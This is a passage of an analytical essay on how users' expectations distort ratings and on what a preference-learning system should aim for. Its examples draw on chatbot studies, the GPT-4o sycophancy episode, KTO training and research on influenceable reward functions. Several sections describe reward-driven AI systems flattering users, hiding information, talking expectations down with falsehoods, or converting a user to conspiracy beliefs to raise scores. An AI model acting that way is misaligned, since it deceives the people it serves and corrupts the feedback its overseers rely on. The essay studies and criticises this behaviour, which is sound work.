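Let q be what the service is worth and r what the customer expected. With η at 1 and λ at 2, Kőszegi and Rabin's formula gives a disappointed customer a total of q + 2(q − r), or 3q − 2r. A pleasantly surprised customer has a total of q + (q − r), or 2q − r. Many combinations of service and expectation produce the same rating:

| Expectation | Service that would earn a 2 | Service that would earn an 8 |
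|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 |

The ratings may not even rank services correctly. Someone who expected an 11 and received an 8 gives a rating of 2, while someone who expected nothing and received a 4 gives a rating of 8.

A system that knows the expectation and both weights can work backwards. In this formula, a rating below the expectation always means that the service was below it too, so the system can tell which version to use. If R is the rating:

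- q = (R + ηλr) / (1 + ηλ), if R is below r
- q = (R + ηr) / (1 + η), if R is at least r

Ana's rating gives (2 + 2 × 8) / 3 = 6, and Ben's gives (8 + 4) / 2 = 6.

The inference is correct only if the system's inputs are right. If the system assumes that Ana expected 7, it infers that the service was worth about 5.3. If it has her expectation right but assumes that λ is 3, it infers 6.5. If it assumes that η is 0.5, it infers 5, the same value Ana infers when she underestimates the weight of her disappointment by half.

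A firm could estimate the weights by giving many customers the same service and asking each beforehand what they expect. Each extra point of expectation should lower the rating by 2 (ηλ) among disappointed customers and by 1 (η) among pleasantly surprised ones. To avoid mistaking harsh scoring for disappointment, the firm should vary customers' expectations, for instance by randomly assigning them different descriptions of the service.

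### The same rating with and without a loss

Knowing that the service was worth 6 still leaves open what Ana's 2 means. At least three different experiences could produce it:

| Ana's experience | What she feels | What she thinks the service is worth | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is disappointed, judges the service correctly and rates how she felt | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| She enjoys the service fully, misjudges it and rates its quality | 6 | 2 | 2 |
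| She is disappointed and blames the service for all of it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The algebra gives a quality of 6 in every row, which is enough if the system is only used to rate the service. But Ana has lost 4 if she was disappointed and nothing if she only misjudged the service. She is also more likely to leave for a worse rival if she thinks the service is worth 2.

Ratings between 2 and 6 are just as ambiguous. A 5 could come from someone who felt as bad as Ana but discounted part of that disappointment when judging the service. It could also come from someone a quarter as sensitive to disappointment as Ana who reported her feelings without any discount.

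If Ana came back, her second rating would help show what she had concluded from her first visit. If she had learned that the service was worth 6, she would expect 6 and rate it 6. If she had concluded that it was worth 2, she would expect 2, be pleasantly surprised and rate it 10. But a customer who thinks a service is worth 2 has little reason to return, so the firm will mostly see second ratings from people who judged it correctly or too generously.

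### Chatbots with misleading descriptions

An experiment on large language models closely resembles Ana and Ben's case. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before using the model, each participant saw a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page accurately described the participant's model in 54 cases, described a better model from the same family in another 54, and described a worse one in the remaining 54. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read that it was GPT-5.

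Participants then worked with their model on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use on one scale and its intelligence on another. After each task, they said whether it had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

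The descriptions did change what people expected. These are the average ratings before anyone had used a model:

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The differences between the oversold and undersold groups were statistically significant on both scales. They were about the same size whether people used chatbots often or rarely.

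GPT-5 graded the quality of the finished work. Better models led to higher grades, but the description made no statistically significant difference. The grades were noisy. Human raters agreed only modestly with one another about the same submissions, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. For work done with GPT models, GPT-5's agreement with the human raters was not statistically significant.

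After the tasks, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised theirs. Those with accurate descriptions also lowered theirs slightly. Morabito and colleagues looked for what predicted these changes. The figures below give the change in impression, in standard deviations, that went with an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
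|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for the quality of the work was statistically significant, but all the others were. This fits the idea that people rate a product by comparing it with what they expected. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each participant answered both sets of questions about the same chatbot, and anything that pleased them could have made all their answers more favorable. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales and were asked at different times. Noisy grades could also have hidden a real link between quality and impressions. Participants who produced better work became somewhat more confident (a correlation of 0.21), so quality may have affected their impressions indirectly.

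A larger study found a much weaker link. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, had 450 online workers use ChatGPT to answer one of six questions, such as how to rank three diets. After every reply, participants said whether it had exceeded, met or missed their expectations. The share of replies that exceeded expectations correlated with final satisfaction at only 0.169, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in how participants ranked on satisfaction. The time they spent writing prompts correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.192. The study did not vary participants' expectations, and a better reply would be more likely both to exceed them and to please the user.

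### Did the sales pitch outlast the product?

Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between oversold and undersold users narrowed with use but did not close. Their paper's title depends on this claim, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The tests in the appendix compare the groups only before they used the models, and the paper includes no test of the gap or table of each group's average ratings after use.

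The reported changes can't fill this gap in the evidence. Before use, oversold participants rated their model's intelligence 0.67 higher than undersold participants did. The oversold group's ratings would have fallen relative to the other group's whether the difference afterwards was 0.3, zero or −0.3. A difference of 0.3 would mean that the description still raised ratings, while −0.3 would mean that overselling had backfired.

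The study was also too small to reliably detect a gap that had shrunk by half. With 54 people in each group, and assuming the spread of ratings stayed the same, such a gap would have had only about a 40% chance of being statistically significant for intelligence and about a 20% chance for usefulness.

Oversold participants also had weaker models on average. Nobody can be oversold the strongest model in a family or undersold the weakest, so two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in their family and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If participants noticed this difference at all, it would have lowered the oversold group's later ratings, and a lasting effect of the description would be larger than the raw gap suggests. Morabito and colleagues adjusted for model strength in one analysis and still found that the more a description oversold a model, the further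 its ratings fell.

The descriptions may also have changed the experience itself. On the initials task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed closer to the chatbot's wording. Undersold participants contributed more of their own ideas. Users who treat a chatbot as a partner may get different service than users who keep telling it to try again.

The paper extends its conclusion to public leaderboards that rank models by users' preferences. That is a larger inference, because voters on Chatbot Arena, the best known of these leaderboards, compare replies from two anonymous models and learn the names only after voting. They may guess which model they are talking to, but they haven't just read a page praising it. The findings apply more directly to reviews and satisfaction surveys, where people know which product they are rating.

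### Correcting in the wrong direction

If the gap between the groups persisted, the ratings moved towards the description, which is called assimilation. A system that corrects only for contrast would then make its errors worse.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each give a rating halfway between what they expected and what the service was worth. Ana gives a 7 and Ben a 5. A system that assumes contrast will see that Ana's rating is below her expectation and add something for disappointment, and that Ben's is above his and subtract something for pleasant surprise:

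| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service is worth | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Rating | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rating after correcting for contrast | 7.67 | 4.5 | 3.17 |

The system would have done better to leave the ratings unchanged, but the right correction in this case is to double each rating and subtract the expectation, which gives (2 × 7) − 8 = 6 for Ana and (2 × 5) − 4 = 6 for Ben.

The direction may also depend on which question the firm asks. After the initials task, undersold participants were more likely than the others to say that the model had exceeded their expectations, as contrast would predict. They also had stronger models, which may explain part of this. But the same flattering description could well raise answers to "How intelligent is it?" and lower answers to "Did it meet your expectations?", in which case a single correction would be wrong for at least one of the questions.

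### Raters whose standards change

Expectations can also change while someone is giving feedback. Researchers who train software agents with human scores met this problem before chatbots became common. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing certain squares. They scored each step from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise. The dog behaved badly, passably or well on its first two runs, depending on the group. On the third run it always took the same passable route. These are the average scores for its first step on that run:

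| Behaviour on the first two runs | Score for the same step on the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it improved on earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. If they were only comparing it with what they had come to expect, those who had seen good behaviour should have scored it most harshly. Instead, those who had seen passable behaviour did, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

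The participants were also teaching, so a low score didn't necessarily mean that they felt let down. A trainer may praise an imperfect step to show a poor learner which way to go, then withhold the praise once the learner can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed a learning method that treats a score as a comparison between an action and the learner's current behaviour. If the dog's usual behaviour is worth 4, an action worth 6 should score 2. Once its usual behaviour is worth 8, the same action should score −2. These scores match Ben's surplus and Ana's shortfall before the formula applies any weights. The method uses the comparison as information, whereas a system that treated the scores as absolute could unlearn a good habit when the trainer stopped praising it.

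Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied scores from 50 people who each watched agents learn three computer games. They proposed that raters reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to pursue its goal. In their plots, similar behaviour often received very different scores, though less clearly in the bowling game. The plots fit their explanation, but inattentive raters could produce the same pattern.

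Their remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave within about five seconds of one another, because they assume her standards barely change in that time. The method treats very small differences as ties and otherwise learns from which behaviour scored higher. Ana's ratings show why this can help. If she expects an 8 and receives services worth 6 and 7, she rates them 2 and 5, which puts them in the right order. If she receives a service worth 5 when she expects only a 4, she rates it 6, so comparing ratings across the two periods would wrongly rank it above the service worth 7.

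In tests, the new method trained agents better than fitting the raw scores did when feedback was high-quality. A version that combined many raters' preferences worked well more consistently. These results don't prove that the raters' standards had shifted, because ignoring small differences and combining raters would also reduce ordinary noise. The method is also hard to apply to services that people use once a month, since Ana's expectations may change between any two of her ratings.

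### How thumbs-up ratings shaped ChatGPT

Many chatbots collect only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which carries less information than a number. Suppose people give a thumbs-up when their total utility is at least 5. Ana, with a total of 2, gives a thumbs-down, and Ben, with 8, gives a thumbs-up. A system that knew both expectations and both weights could no longer work out that the service was worth 6, but it could infer from Ana's response that the service was worth less than 7, and from Ben's that it was worth at least 4.5.

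On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The updated model flattered its users and, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI withdrew the update four days after releasing it.

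In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post, it blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. It believed that together they had weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI tests promising versions of a model on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they use the product. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some expert testers thought the update seemed slightly "off", but favourable ratings in these tests persuaded the company to release it.

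OpenAI's explanation concerns flattery, so the episode is not evidence that disappointed expectations distorted the ratings. If anything, it shows that ratings can mislead even when expectations don't distort them. When a company assigns versions at random and users don't know which one they have, both groups start with the same expectations on average, so a difference in their ratings must come from the versions. The users in these tests apparently did prefer the flattering model, and recording their expectations would not have revealed what was wrong with it.

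OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Ana's case, the error was in her forecast. Her long-term satisfaction would be a better guide, at least if the service were steady enough for her expectation to settle at 6.

### A reference point without a user

*KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a popular way to train language models on such labels. The method adapts the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses, so its formula has a reference point and separate weights for good and bad outcomes. Neither the outcome nor the reference point is anything that a user experienced or expected, so the method doesn't take disappointment into account, although its name may suggest that it does.

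The outcome is a measure of how training has changed the probability of a reply:

- outcome = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under a fixed reference model)

The reference point, z₀, is the average of this quantity over the replies that the model in training would produce. This average is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far training has moved one from the other. *SLIME* (2026) explains that developers estimate it from mismatched outputs in the same batch of training data.

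The formula then gives each labelled reply a value, which training tries to increase:

- value = λ_D × σ(β × (outcome − z₀)), if the label is "desirable"
- value = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − outcome)), if the label is "undesirable"

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the value responds. If training has doubled a reply's probability from 1% to 2%, the outcome is about 0.69. With z₀ at 0.2 and β and both weights at 1, the value is about 0.62 if the label is "desirable" and 0.38 if it is "undesirable".

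If Ben gave this reply a thumbs-up and Ana gave it a thumbs-down, the two calculations would differ only in the label, and neither would include Ana's 8 or Ben's 4. Training would raise the reply's probability because of Ben's rating and lower it because of Ana's, just as it would if Ben had liked the reply and Ana had found it bad.

Developers choose the weights, so these don't measure anyone's loss aversion either. *SLIME* notes that developers can use them to compensate for having far fewer labels of one kind than of the other. *KTO* acknowledges that its estimate of the reference point is biased, but argues that a person's would be too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently rated. The method doesn't test this analogy by asking people what they expected.

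Later research has kept the same basic approach. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same reference point to train models that write code. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, add a description of how people misperceive probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. They point out that nobody has access to the probabilities users actually perceive, so they assume the distortions have the same shape as in experiments with money. These methods may train models well, but a developer who wanted to account for Ana's disappointment would have to collect different data.

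### Data that could separate the explanations

A firm could begin by varying customers' expectations at random while keeping the service the same. It could do this honestly by showing some customers an accurate list of the service's strengths and others an accurate, plain description. Customers would say beforehand what they predicted they would get, rather than what they thought they were owed. The firm should leave some customers out of this step, because being asked for a prediction may make people notice a shortfall they would otherwise have ignored.

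Hiding the product's identity from another group would show how much its reputation affects ratings. In the chatbot study, some people could use each model without seeing its name or a description. They would still have expectations from other chatbots, but those expectations would not favour any of the six models over the others.

To find out what a low rating means, the firm would also need to measure how customers feel during the service. Some days later, it would need to have them choose between the same service and an alternative they already know, when they can be certain what each will provide. By then nothing should surprise them and any bad mood should have passed, so their choice should depend on what they think the service is worth. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiments with the annoying noise used this kind of delayed decision.

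Customers with high expectations should then differ from those with low expectations as follows:

| Explanation of their lower ratings | Feelings during the service | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| A real loss, with no misjudgement | Worse | No difference |
| A misjudgement, with no loss | No difference | Reject the service more often |
| Both | Worse | Reject the service more often |
| The description changed what they count as a good score | No difference | No difference |

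Morabito and colleagues' study ended after one session, so it could not distinguish these explanations. In a follow-up, researchers could invite the same participants back a week later, let them choose between the model they had used and another they had since tried, and pay them for the quality of their work so that the choice mattered.

Measuring feelings is the weakest part of this design, because people who think badly of a service may also say that they felt worse while using it. Asking about the experience and the service separately should help but may not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied how people compare short sequences of an agent's behaviour. By one rule, a person might prefer the sequence that collects more reward, and by another, the one that comes closer to the best possible decisions.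 A system that assumes the wrong rule may learn the wrong goal from people's answers.

Researchers tried to get people to follow a particular rule. Showing participants the relevant calculations and training them both worked well, but rewording the question had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings. On a new kind of task, participants trained in one of the rules did not follow it at all, possibly because they were tired. So a firm that asks Ana to rate "the service itself, leaving aside what you expected" can't assume she will. It could check by randomly varying customers' expectations before asking the question. If customers who received the same service still answered differently depending on what they expected, they would not have left their expectations aside.

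## Should a preference learner respect, correct or lower expectations?

A preference learner that can tell why Ana's rating is low still needs a goal. Let q be the quality of a service, measured by its intrinsic utility, and r the customer's expectation. The three responses from the start of the example then become three objectives:

- Respect: choose q to maximise total utility, taking r as given.
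- Correct: choose q to maximise intrinsic utility, ignoring r.
- Lower: choose both q and r to maximise total utility.

Respect and Lower use the same formula, again with η at 1 and λ at 2. They differ only in that Lower lets the system change r. If a developer trains a system to respect expectations and the system's messages happen to affect those expectations, the training will reward the system for lowering them.

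### Giving more to people who expected more

An extra unit of quality raises Ana's total by 3 and Ben's by only 2, so Respect improves Ana's service first. If the same money could buy either 1 unit for Ana or 1.4 units for Ben, Respect would still spend it on Ana, because the gain would be 3 rather than 2.8, while Correct would spend it on Ben.

The policies differ more if the system has a fixed amount of quality to share out. Suppose it has 12 units:

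| Aim | Ana's service | Ben's service | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal services | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Highest combined total (Respect) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Equal totals | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

A system that respects expectations takes 2 from Ben and gives it to Ana, so that each gets what they expected. If Ben expects a 4 because firms have always treated him badly, the system will go on treating him badly and record an improvement. He could protect himself by claiming to have expected an 8, but so could everyone else, and the system would then reward exaggeration.

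Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in *What Is Equality? Part 1: Equality of Welfare* (1981). He imagines a society that has made everyone equally well off. One member, Louis, then deliberately acquires expensive tastes and needs more money to be as satisfied as before. To keep welfare equal, the society would have to give him the money at everyone else's expense. Dworkin thinks this would be unfair and concludes that people should have fair shares of resources, from which they pay for their own tastes. A system that aimed for equal totals would treat Ana much as that society treats Louis.

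Dworkin also describes Jude, who wants little and so has received less than everyone else. Jude reads Hemingway and develops a taste for watching bullfights. Dworkin sees nothing unfair in giving him more, because he would still have no more than an equal share. Ben could make the same argument if he found out what other customers get and began to expect a 6.

Ana did not deliberately form high expectations, though; she believed some reviews. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen replies to Dworkin that people deserve compensation for expensive tastes if they could not have helped forming them or cannot now get rid of them. Ana may meet the first condition, but accurate information would probably correct her expectation, and providing it would cost the firm much less than improving its service.

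The comparison with expensive tastes fails if the firm created Ana's expectation by promising her an 8. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that she wants this assurance, must do it unless she releases him. On this view, the firm owes Ana the missing 2. A learner that respects expectations would favour her, but it would favour her just as much if a stranger had led her to expect an 8. It would also overlook Ben if the firm had promised him an 8 and he hadn't believed it.

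### What a correction leaves out

Correct treats Ana and Ben alike, and neither can get better service by claiming to be disappointed. But it gives no weight to a pain that may be real. Suppose the system can offer a customer a certain 6, or a service that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 13. The second has an average quality of 6.5, so Correct chooses it. If the customer knows the odds, its average total utility is only 3.25, compared with 6 for the certain service. The choice raises her average quality by 0.5 but, if disappointment counts in full, lowers her gain-loss utility by 3.25.

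Correcting expectations also overrules what Ana reports. She rates the service a 2, and the system acts as though she had rated it a 6. Her behaviour alone can't justify this. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is without making some normative assumptions. Treating Ana's disappointment as an error is one such assumption.

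The system could instead ask Ana. Franklin and colleagues think that any ethics of changing people's preferences needs to take into account their "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Ana might say that she wants the system to ignore her passing moods and find her the best service, or that unpleasant surprises spoil her week and she would give up some quality to avoid them. Her answer would be better evidence than a developer's guess, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

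### Three ways to add 6

If the system can influence r as well as q, it has several ways of raising Ana's total from 2 to 8:

| What the system does | Quality | Expectation | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the service | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Talks her down | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Talks her down further and makes the service worse | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Under Lower, talking people's expectations down counts as just as good as improving the service, so the system will choose whichever is easier. Talking usually is, so the system may never improve anything. This is a stronger reason to distrust Lower than the absurd totals that very low expectations produce, because it applies to ordinary numbers.

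A firm can lower a correct expectation only by deceiving the customer or giving her worse service. If customers had rational expectations, deception would fail too, and most of the gains from lowering expectations would disappear. Lower would then recommend the same service as Correct when quality is certain. When quality varies, Lower would also favor making it more predictable, which requires no deception.

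Ana's 8 was wrong, so the system has a third possibility, which is to tell her the truth. This lowers her expectation to 6 and raises her total by 4, or by less if the news itself upsets her. The other 2 points from talking her down to 4 depend on a falsehood. Truthfulness also works against the system's score in Ben's case, because he expects too little:

| What the system tells them | Ana's total | Ben's total | Combined |
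|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| The truth to both | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The truth to Ana only | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| That both should expect a 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A system that maximises the combined total without lying will correct Ana's expectations but not Ben's. Ben enjoys his surprise, but his low expectations could harm him later if they stop him from complaining or looking for something better, so a rule against false statements is not enough.

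Low expectations could also make the service itself worth less. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports a 2022 study in which people who had high expectations of an adaptive system thought it performed better. Their expectations also correlated strongly with how well they did the task. If persuading Ana to expect only 4 cut the value of her service from 6 to 5, her total would be 6, no better than if she had heard the truth and kept the full 6.

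### Saving the best until last

In Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong's model of misattribution, low expectations can improve a customer's lasting opinion of a service. The service's designer wants her to think as highly of it as possible after a fixed number of visits. She mistakes some of her surprise for quality and doesn't suspect the designer's motives. The designer's tactics would not improve an unbiased customer's opinion.

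Lowering her first expectation makes the first visit seem better by contrast, but also gives her a lower opinion to start from. The result depends on how firmly she holds that opinion. Suppose the service is a 6 and that, as before, she believes the weight of gain-loss utility is 0.5 when it is really 1. Her opinion after one visit is:

| Her first expectation | If it counts as a quarter of a visit | If it counts as a whole visit |
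|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.13 | 5.33 |
| 0 | 6.4 | 4 |

With these parameters, their general result implies that the designer should lower her expectation as far as possible if it carries less weight than a third of a visit, and leave it alone if it carries more than about 0.42. Lowering expectations therefore works only on people with almost no idea what to expect, and even then the gain here is small.

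The designer can influence customers with firmer opinions by changing the order of their visits. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong prove that if the first expectation has enough weight (more than half a visit in our example), a given set of visits leaves the best impression when ordered from worst to best. They cite an experiment by Ross and Simonson (1991) in which people who tried two video games would pay significantly more for the pair if they had played the better one last.

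A designer who can also move quality between visits does best to save the improvement for the end. Suppose a customer will visit three times and starts out expecting a 6, which she weights as much as one visit. The designer can provide three 8s, or two 6s and then a 12. An unbiased customer would end with an estimate of 7.5 either way. A customer who misattributes surprise to quality ends at about 7.75 after three 8s, but at 8 after the late improvement, because each early improvement raises the standard that later visits have to meet.

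With enough visits, the designer can do even better by making the first one disappointing, provided the customer doesn't leave. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong also note that if improvements become harder to produce as quality rises, the designer would accept lower total quality to make the ending better. Customers would then remember the visits as better even though their total quality was lower.

A recommender system could produce similar effects without any human designer. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes users whose interest in a kind of content grows when it is surprisingly good relative to a baseline and shrinks when it is surprisingly bad. A user with a low enough baseline could come to like sports videos that would otherwise have put her off. In simulations, Curmei and colleagues found that engagement and diversity,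 two common measures of success, could fail to show whether a recommender was working well, but they warn that their models need testing against data from real systems.

### Scores that a system can change

Ana's way of judging a service can change, and the system can help to change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes actions and collects rewards. It adds a person's "cognitive state", which determines how she scores each action and which the system's actions can change. This state includes beliefs, so the model covers Ana's expectation.

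Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who would score a system −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores them at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that tries to maximize the total of the scores he gives at each step does best by converting him. They prove that in a simple class of such cases, if the changed person gives higher scores on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change him.

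Persuading Ana to expect less is similar. If it carried a one-time penalty of 20 and raised her total by 6 on each visit, the gains would exceed the penalty by the fourth visit. But the proof assumes that the person can't change back, and Ana can. After a few visits she will know that the service is a 6, so a system that relies on deceiving her will have to find new customers or keep lying to existing ones.

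Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Several differ in which version of the person does the judging, and we can apply them to Ana by asking which expectation the system should use:

| Expectation used to judge the service | Result for Ana |
|---|---|
| The one she has at the time | The system gains by talking her down |
| The one she has at the end | One message before the final survey improves the score of every earlier visit |
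| The one she had at the start | The system still judges by an 8 after she has learned to expect a 6 |
| The one she would have had without the system | The system gains nothing by telling her the truth |
| One that the developer chooses | The developer must decide which is right |

They think standard methods of training chatbots on human comparisons resemble the second row, because people judge replies after reading them. This gives a system an incentive to win over its judges by flattering them or hiding information. The third row avoids this incentive but keeps outdated standards in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a personalised assistant tied closely to a user's past preferences will fit her less and less well as the world changes.

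The last row includes Correct as a special case. If the developer always uses the accurate expectation, there is no gain or loss, and only the quality of the service remains.

Another of their objectives requires that the person's standards develop as they would have without the system. For Ana, this would rule out telling her the helpful truth as well as the lie. A system that considers only the next step is no safer, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system has to look further ahead to avoid it.

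Their last proposal allows a system to influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard they might come to have. Giving Ana a better service passes, since she would prefer it whatever she expected. Lowering her expectations and then cutting the quality to 4 fails. Lowering her expectations while still providing a 6 also passes, but it gains the system nothing, because someone who expects an 8 gives the 6 the same score whether or not the system has spoken. To forbid the lie, we must add that Ana minds being lied to. That objection could be one of what Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences", which concern how a person's preferences are formed.

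### Telling an honest forecast from manipulation

A forecast and a manipulative message can lower Ana's expectation by the same amount, so the size of the change doesn't distinguish them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm.

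The incentive is present in both cases, since telling Ana the truth also raises her total. Intent, in their sense, means that the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will serve a goal, which an honest forecaster might also do. Harm may not distinguish the cases either. One definition they discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. If disappointment counts in full and Ana has no choices to make, persuading her to expect only 4 makes her better off, so it isn't manipulation by that test.

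Covertness separates the cases more clearly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because people who don't know that someone is trying to influence them can't consent or resist. An honest forecaster could tell Ana what it was doing, but a system that talks people down has to hide its purpose, because a customer who learned that it always forecasts 2 too low would add 2 to each forecast.

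This suggests that the system should tell customers its best estimate of quality, whether that raises or lowers their ratings. Under this rule, it must tell Ana to expect a 6 instead of an 8, and Ben to expect a 6 instead of a 4. An auditor could test the system by comparing its forecasts with later measurements of quality, and would easily catch one that was usually too pessimistic.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. In pretests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint most of them. They tried three honest remedies: stating its accuracy, explaining with examples how it recognised a request, and letting users adjust how readily it highlighted sentences.

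The two studies had 150 and 400 participants. One version of the assistant made few false highlights but missed more requests, and the other did the reverse. The two versions were equally accurate, but people thought the first was less accurate and were less willing to accept it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false highlight is easier to deal with than a missed meeting. Their remedies significantly increased satisfaction and acceptance for the first version. The adjustable control may also have helped simply because people like having control.

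Earlier marketing studies had mostly set expectations by deceiving people, for instance by showing them only a product's bad reviews. Kocielnik and colleagues thought this would work less well on people who kept using a system and saw how it performed. Honest expectation-setting has since become ordinary design advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends telling new users what a product can and can't do, and warns that people expect too much of products that seem human.

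Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask for more than accurate forecasts. They propose judging an AI system by how it affects the way people's preferences develop over time. They want preferences to change in ways that people would endorse on reflection and that have a sound basis in evidence, with limits on manipulation. They cite reference-dependent models as one way to represent preferences that change with expectations. Their criteria would favour telling both Ana and Ben the truth, but leave open how much any disappointment Ana still feels should count.

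### Sellers who raise expectations

A seller may gain more by raising expectations than by lowering them. *Regular prices and sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) models a shop with no competitors and a loss-averse customer who correctly anticipates its range of prices. Unpredictable sales let the shop get more for a pair of shoes than they are worth to her, which it could not do if it always charged the same price.

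Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, η is 1 and λ is 3. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's solution, the sale prices run from $30 to about $49, and the regular price is about $88. The lowest sale prices are low enough that she knows she would buy. Since she now expects to own the shoes some of the time, going home without them would feel like a loss, which makes slightly higher prices hard to refuse too. She ends up planning to buy at every price, including $88, to avoid the uncertainty. The average price she pays can also exceed $60. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this pricing "manipulative" because it leads her to outcomes that she would have rejected in advance.

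Antonio Rosato describes a related tactic in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (2016). A shop advertises a bargain but stocks only a few units. Customers arrive expecting to take something home, and those who find the bargain sold out buy a similar product at a high price to avoid leaving with nothing.

In these models, a purchase can overstate how much the customer values the product. A preference learner that saw her pay $88 for the shoes would wrongly infer that they were worth at least that much to her, and might recommend more of the same. Heidhues and Kőszegi say they know of no compelling evidence on how important their mechanism is, though it fits supermarket prices, which usually return to a fixed regular price after a sale. In their model, the problem disappears when two shops announce their prices before the customer chooses between them. Both then charge a fixed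 price, because she avoids any shop that would manipulate her.

### Mixing the policies

A developer could compromise among the three objectives by recording quality and disappointment separately. Ana's entry would then be a quality of 6 and a disappointment of 4, instead of a single score of 2. The firm could see whether to improve the service or its advertising, and anyone reviewing the system could check whether ratings had risen because the service got better or because customers expected less.

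The objection to recording quality and disappointment separately is that someone still has to decide how to weigh them. To choose between a certain 6 and a gamble between 0 and 13, they must decide how much quality to give up to avoid disappointment. Separate records are most useful when one option is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, if two services have the same average quality, the system can choose the more predictable one without settling whether disappointment is a welfare loss.

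The developer could also give the system no credit for lowering expectations, but charge it for disappointment that its own claims caused. The score would be the quality of the service minus that charge:

| Case | Ana's total | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews led her to expect 8, and she gets a 6 | 2 | 6 |
| The system tells her to expect a 6, and she gets a 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The system talks her down to 4, and she gets a 6 | 8 | 6 |
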